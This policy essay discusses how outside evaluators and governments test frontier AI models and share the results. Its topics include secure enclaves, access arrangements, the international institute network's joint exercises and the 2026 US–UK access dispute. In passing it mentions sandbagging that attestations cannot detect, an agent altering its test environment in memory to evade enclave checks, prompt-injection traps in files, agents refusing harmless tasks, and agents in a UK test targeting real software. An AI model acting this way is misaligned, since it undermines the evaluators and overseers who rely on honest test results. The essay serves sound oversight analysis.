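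A sealed test loses some of the benefits of close contact between the two sides. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that repeated testing by the two institutes finds more complex weaknesses than single evaluations do. At critical stages, Anthropic's staff talked with the testers every day.

Long tests of agents are harder still. An agent may need a simulated company network, dozens of software tools and many hours. The evaluator would have to put all of it inside the enclave or open a connection to the outside, which weakens the enclave's isolation. The computation needed for proofs also grows quickly. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model above made 1,000 runs of a million tokens each. At FlashProve's rate, the proofs would take about 650 days on one chip, though a developer could spread the work over many. The true total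 would be considerably higher, because the rate comes from texts of about 1,000 tokens and part of the work grows faster than the length of the text. The proofs would also cover only the model's calculations, so the evaluator would need separate evidence of what the simulated network sent back.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make tests of dangerous agents safer, because an agent that tampered with its own test environment would change the fingerprints and halt the machine. This is doubtful because the method they describe takes the fingerprints as the software loads, so an agent that later altered the environment in memory would not necessarily change them.

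### A correct calculation of a poor test

An attestation or a proof confirms that certain code ran on a certain model, but running a weak test in an enclave does not make it stronger. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that AILuminate, from which AVERI drew its prompts, uses single artificial prompts, does not test longer conversations and has substantial uncertainty in its results. Google's pilot protected those prompts carefully, but a good score on them would still be little evidence of how the model responds to a user who spends an hour trying to get past its refusals.

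Attestations and proofs do not reveal sandbagging. Each also covers only a single run, so a developer can still share only the run with the most favorable results.

### The ordinary alternatives

Most outside testing uses none of this technology. The evaluator relies on contracts, locked doors or the law instead.

| Arrangement | Who can see the questions | What the evaluator can do with the model |
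|---|---|---|
| Gated interface (an API with special permissions) | The developer, unless it keeps a promise not to look | Send prompts, sometimes with filters off |
| Supervised work at the developer's offices | Probably the developer, since it owns the computers | Inspect internals, read documents and question staff |
| Classified government facility | Cleared officials, and the developer if the model stays on its servers | Whatever the agreement allows |
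| Secure enclave | Only the evaluator, if the enclave holds | Run code that both sides approved |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer | Check a score, without touching the model |

A gated interface is quick and inexpensive, and it works well when the questions are easy to replace. An expert who invents new attacks every day loses little if the developer reads yesterday's. A gated interface is a poor choice for DualChem, because experts wrote its 600 questions, others with doctorates reviewed them, and nobody will want to repeat that work for each new model.

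Supervised work gives evaluators the deepest view of a company, and METR's employee-level access at Anthropic is the most advanced example. Supervision protects the developer's secrets far better than the evaluator's, because the developer can watch what leaves the building. An evaluator could bring held-out questions on its own locked machine, but the developer might still see them when they are given to the model.

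Classified facilities suit tests whose questions are secret, such as those based on knowledge of foreign weapons programmes. The American agreements of May 2026 allow testing in such environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. If the developer installs its model there, officials can keep the questions completely hidden from the company. But the developer then has to trust the government with its weights, and independent researchers and foreign regulators have no access.

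An enclave is the most promising of these options for a fixed test that an evaluator wants to use on many models over several years, because only an enclave can protect both the questions and the weights without giving either to a government. NIST has a research agreement with OpenMined to develop this kind of testing. An evaluator could start with a gated interface or an office visit, find out which attacks work, and turn the best ones into a fixed set for the enclave.

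Developers should not use the shortage of such technology as a reason to delay outside testing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns not get in the way of safety-critical evaluations. A developer that can't yet offer an enclave can still let a trusted evaluator work in its offices on a laptop it provides.

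## Passing results from one government to another

A government that has tested a model often needs somebody else's permission before it can tell another government what it found. Suppose UK AISI tests an unreleased American model and finds that the model can break into hospital networks without human help. Australian officials would want to know, because their hospitals run much of the same software. But the developer, the American government and Britain's security services might each object.

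### Who has to agree

The developer usually supplies its model on confidential terms and may ask for those terms to cover the government's own findings, as OpenAI does with outside evaluators. Even a developer that trusts Australia in principle can't easily check how every foreign institute stores its files, so refusing them all is simpler.

The American government may have contributed to the test as well. Intelligence agencies follow a rule called originator control, under which the agency that produced a piece of information decides who else may receive it, no matter how many allies already have it. If the NSA lent UK AISI a classified hacking task, Britain would need American consent before telling Australia how the model did on it. The rule makes agencies more willing to share because they expect recipients not to pass their secrets on.

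Governments defend this rule strongly. In 2010, the English Court of Appeal released seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the US had held at Guantánamo Bay. The US had warned that it might share less intelligence with Britain if the paragraphs were published. The court released them anyway, partly because an American judge had already made the substance public. In 2013, Parliament made such material much harder to obtain through the courts.

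Originator control works less well for an evaluation than for an ordinary intelligence report. One test may combine a company's model, one government's questions and another government's staff, and each contributor can block the sharing of the result. Intelligence agencies partially solve this with a "tearline", which separates a sensitive report from a less sensitive version that more allies may read. UK AISI could agree with the developer on the outline of such a version before a test, when neither side knows whether the result will be embarrassing.

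A government can also block the sharing of a result on national security grounds, even when the developer is willing to share it. Earlier in 2026, the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard. European law, as written, is more permissive. The AI Act lets authorities exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement, though UK AISI might not qualify because it is not a regulator.

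### A proposal for what to share

Nine countries and the European Union belong to an international network of government AI institutes that began in 2024. At its first meeting, the participants promised to share results from their domestic evaluations "as appropriate", but did not settle what that meant. In March 2025, Thurnherr's *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* suggested an answer for the British and American institutes, which had the most to share.

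Thurnherr scores each kind of information on two risks and three benefits. The risks are that companies will stop trusting the institute and that a leak will help rival states or criminals. The benefits are wider agreement about the dangers of AI, more trust in the two institutes, and greater capacity at the other institutes. If a piece of information seems useful to share, the institute then asks whether it is proprietary and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. It shares the information if both answers are no, and withholds it from the network if either is yes. If neither is yes but one or both are unclear, it decides case by case.

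| Group | What it contains | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Evaluation and risk management standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute | Share |
| "Gray area" | Early research, risk forecasts, detailed test methods, results of tests on released models, and pre-release results once the model is out | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Pre-release results before the model is out, access to unreleased models, model weights and other trade secrets, reports of cyberattacks on developers | Withhold from the network, but perhaps tell a close ally |

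Most of what another government would want falls in the gray area. Detailed test methods would help a new institute run its own evaluations, but a criminal could use them to draw out the same dangerous abilities from a model. Evaluation results would give members a shared understanding of the most advanced models, though a developer might object to having its own results shared. Thurnherr thinks the level of detail matters and accepts that future work should divide these categories further.

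Pre-release results move from the high-trust group to the gray area when the developer releases the model. Before then, a leak could show commercial competitors what is coming, help a rival state catch up, and lead the developer to stop cooperating with the institute. After release, anyone can start to measure the model's abilities, so an old score reveals less.

This reasoning is sound for scores but not for weaknesses in safeguards. A jailbreak becomes more dangerous on release day, because attackers can then use it on a public product, so the institute should wait for a patch before sharing it. The delay also leaves other governments unaware of a danger until their citizens have the model. If the model is open-weight, no one can withdraw it by then. An institute could lessen this problem by sending a short warning before release, such as "expect a model that can attack small networks,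 and repair known flaws now", and sharing the details later.

Thurnherr also warns that sharing takes staff time and could lead every institute to adopt the same methods and make the same mistakes. The proposal's least secure assumption turned out to be that Britain, like the US, has frontier developers of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and Britain depends on American firms for nearly all the models it most wants to test.

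### The network's joint tests

The network has run three joint exercises. They mostly tested methods, so members could cooperate without exchanging many secrets.

| Exercise | Who led | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | The US, the UK and Singapore | Academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages, using Meta's Llama 3.1 |
| February 2025 | Singapore, with Japan and the UK | Safeguards in ten languages |
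| July 2025 | Singapore for fraud and leaks of personal data, the UK for hacking | AI agents |

Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK took part in the second and third exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts the US as missing only from the third, but *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists no American participant in the second either.

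For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models with them, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while Japan and Australia also ran their own in Japanese and Mandarin. Native speakers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaks. Vij and colleagues do not say which model got which score, although anyone could download both and repeat the test.

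The exercise also showed that a result can lose its meaning in another country. Canada's institute tested Cantonese prompts and judged the answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so helping was legal there.

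The third exercise was harder to grade. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were requests to commit fraud. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's data to a stranger. The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%.

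A government that received only those averages could easily misread them. An agent failed if it did something harmful, but on some tasks it also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, so a low pass rate partly reflects limited ability. The institutes also ran each combination of model and language only once, and a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

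Two other AI models marked the same work and disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the language and the marking model. The models were usually too lenient. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that relied on automatic marking to save money would have the least reliable results in some of the languages that large developers test least.

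The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests. So several institutes have practised running compatible evaluations, which mutual recognition would require, but none has promised to accept another's results.

Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise. In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The US is still a member. In 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice, which covers choosing benchmarks, eliciting abilities, keeping logs and making results comparable, according to the AI Security Institute's *International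 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Most of this is among Thurnherr's "no brainers". The network's public work has spread methods much more than findings about unreleased models.

### The dispute over British access

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations had access to the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its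 release, according to Mint.

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners got the models. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the official added that these were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

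It isn't clear how many models Britain was unable to test. Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats these as models that UK AISI could not test, but neither company had confirmed this. OpenAI had also submitted Astra to the American review, and the US may have tested it first, so Astra's case does not disprove the official's claim of a consistent policy.

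The American argument has some merit when a model is good at hacking. Each extra organisation with access is another place where someone could steal the model, so a country has a reason to repair its own systems first. Officials could also have cited UK AISI's accident in July, when agents in its tests targeted real software projects, although the official who spoke to Politico did not mention it.

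But this argument justifies a short head start more than excluding an ally. British hospitals and banks face the same attackers, and UK AISI may find dangers that American testers miss. Testing in sequence also takes longer. If the US government used all 30 days that the June order allows and UK AISI then needed two weeks, the developer would have to delay its release by two weeks or release without the British results. Under commercial pressure, many companies would release without them.

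The British government played down the problem in public, saying that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the risks crossed national borders. The timing was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations presenting Britain as an "honest broker" on AI and calling for a single set of global principles. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard.

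The US soon changed course. On October 12, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. He said it was already testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He did not list all the models, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph, attributes the reversal to lobbying by Narayan, but Narayan himself credited a recent summit with King Charles III that brought together ministers and technology executives, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

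Access has continued since then, at least to OpenAI's models. On December 1, UK AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Both completed "Zero Energy", a simulated attack on a research company's network that UK AISI had spent five months building and considered its hardest test. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). OpenAI said the institute had used a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. UK AISI published the result about two weeks after the model's release, which is roughly the order Thurnherr recommends.

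Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". UK AISI's agreements are with the developers, and the September request showed that the developers' own government can interrupt them without changing their wording. Britain regained access because it had a minister to lobby, a close alliance and the best-funded institute of its kind, a combination few other countries have.

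### Countries without an institute or a developer

Most governments can't test an unreleased model and have no domestic developer to question, so they depend on published findings and whatever an ally chooses to tell them. This works better for some kinds of results than for others.

Findings about AI models' hacking ability are useful almost everywhere, because office networks around the world run much the same software. After the December tests, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that assessments of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. It told organisations to disconnect any system that doesn't need the internet and to take old systems offline. A government with no AI specialists could give the same advice the next day. It would only need to know that UK AISI had tested the models with their safeguards switched off, on a simulated network that nobody was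 defending.

Findings about safeguards are less useful abroad. In the second joint exercise, the two models' Kiswahili results differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category of harm. In Kiswahili and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. A Tanzanian ministry would learn none of this from a British summary of English-language tests. It could rely on an ally's findings about a model's capabilities, but it would need local testers to find out how the model responds to Tanzanian users.

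Kenya, the network's only African member, has an institute but still depends on others. In the third exercise, it wrote ten new fraud tasks, translated material and marked answers in Kiswahili, while Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring system. Adan and colleagues argue that contributing this way does not give a country the power to decide what to test or the ability to repeat the work. They want every participant in a joint exercise to have direct access to the models and lead at least one part. Their evidence comes from documents, which can't show whether Kenya wanted a bigger role. Neither Kenya nor Canada, a much richer country, has any documented model runs.

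Adan and colleagues also examined 12 African evaluation projects, and their findings suggest that computing power is not always the main obstacle. A study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on one consumer-grade graphics card, although researchers in Barcelona designed and analysed it. Sunbird AI in Uganda needed about 20 hours of graphics-chip time for a speech recognition study. These studies did not test for weapons knowledge, but evaluators also need little computing power of their own to check a chatbot's refusals in a local language through an API. Skilled staff and lasting funding are harder to find. All 12 projects ran on temporary resources, and none documented access to an unreleased model.

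A summary from a trusted ally can be much better than nothing, but trust in the ally is not enough. Before the Iraq war, German intelligence gave the United States reports from a defector known as Curveball, who described mobile biological weapons laboratories. American analysts could not question him themselves, and some German doubts never reached the people who used his claims. In 2003 the American secretary of state presented the laboratories, which Curveball had made up, to the United Nations as fact.

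A government that receives a summary of an AI evaluation from an ally should ask which model version was tested, with what settings, on what date, and how hard the testers tried to elicit the model's capabilities. It should also ask whether a developer or another government removed anything, even if the ally can't say what. If it passes the summary on, it should keep the caveats attached.

The ally's own interests affect when it sends the summary. The US wanted to secure its own systems before Britain saw new models. Britain could apply the same reasoning to Australia, and Australia to its Pacific neighbours. Each delay might be defensible on its own, but the last country to hear would probably be the one with the weakest defences.

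Some people want an international body to help pass on results. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes linking the network of institutes to the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members come from different regions and disciplines. That could give more countries a say in what the institutes measure, but the panel would still need developers or their governments to supply confidential results. In October 2026, about 400 scientists called for an international body to set rules for containing AI systems capable of hacking and to keep a registry of serious incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). They want the registry to become public eventually. Once it is public, Kenya could learn of an accident in a British test without asking Britain, but the registry would not include the results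 of tests that went as planned.
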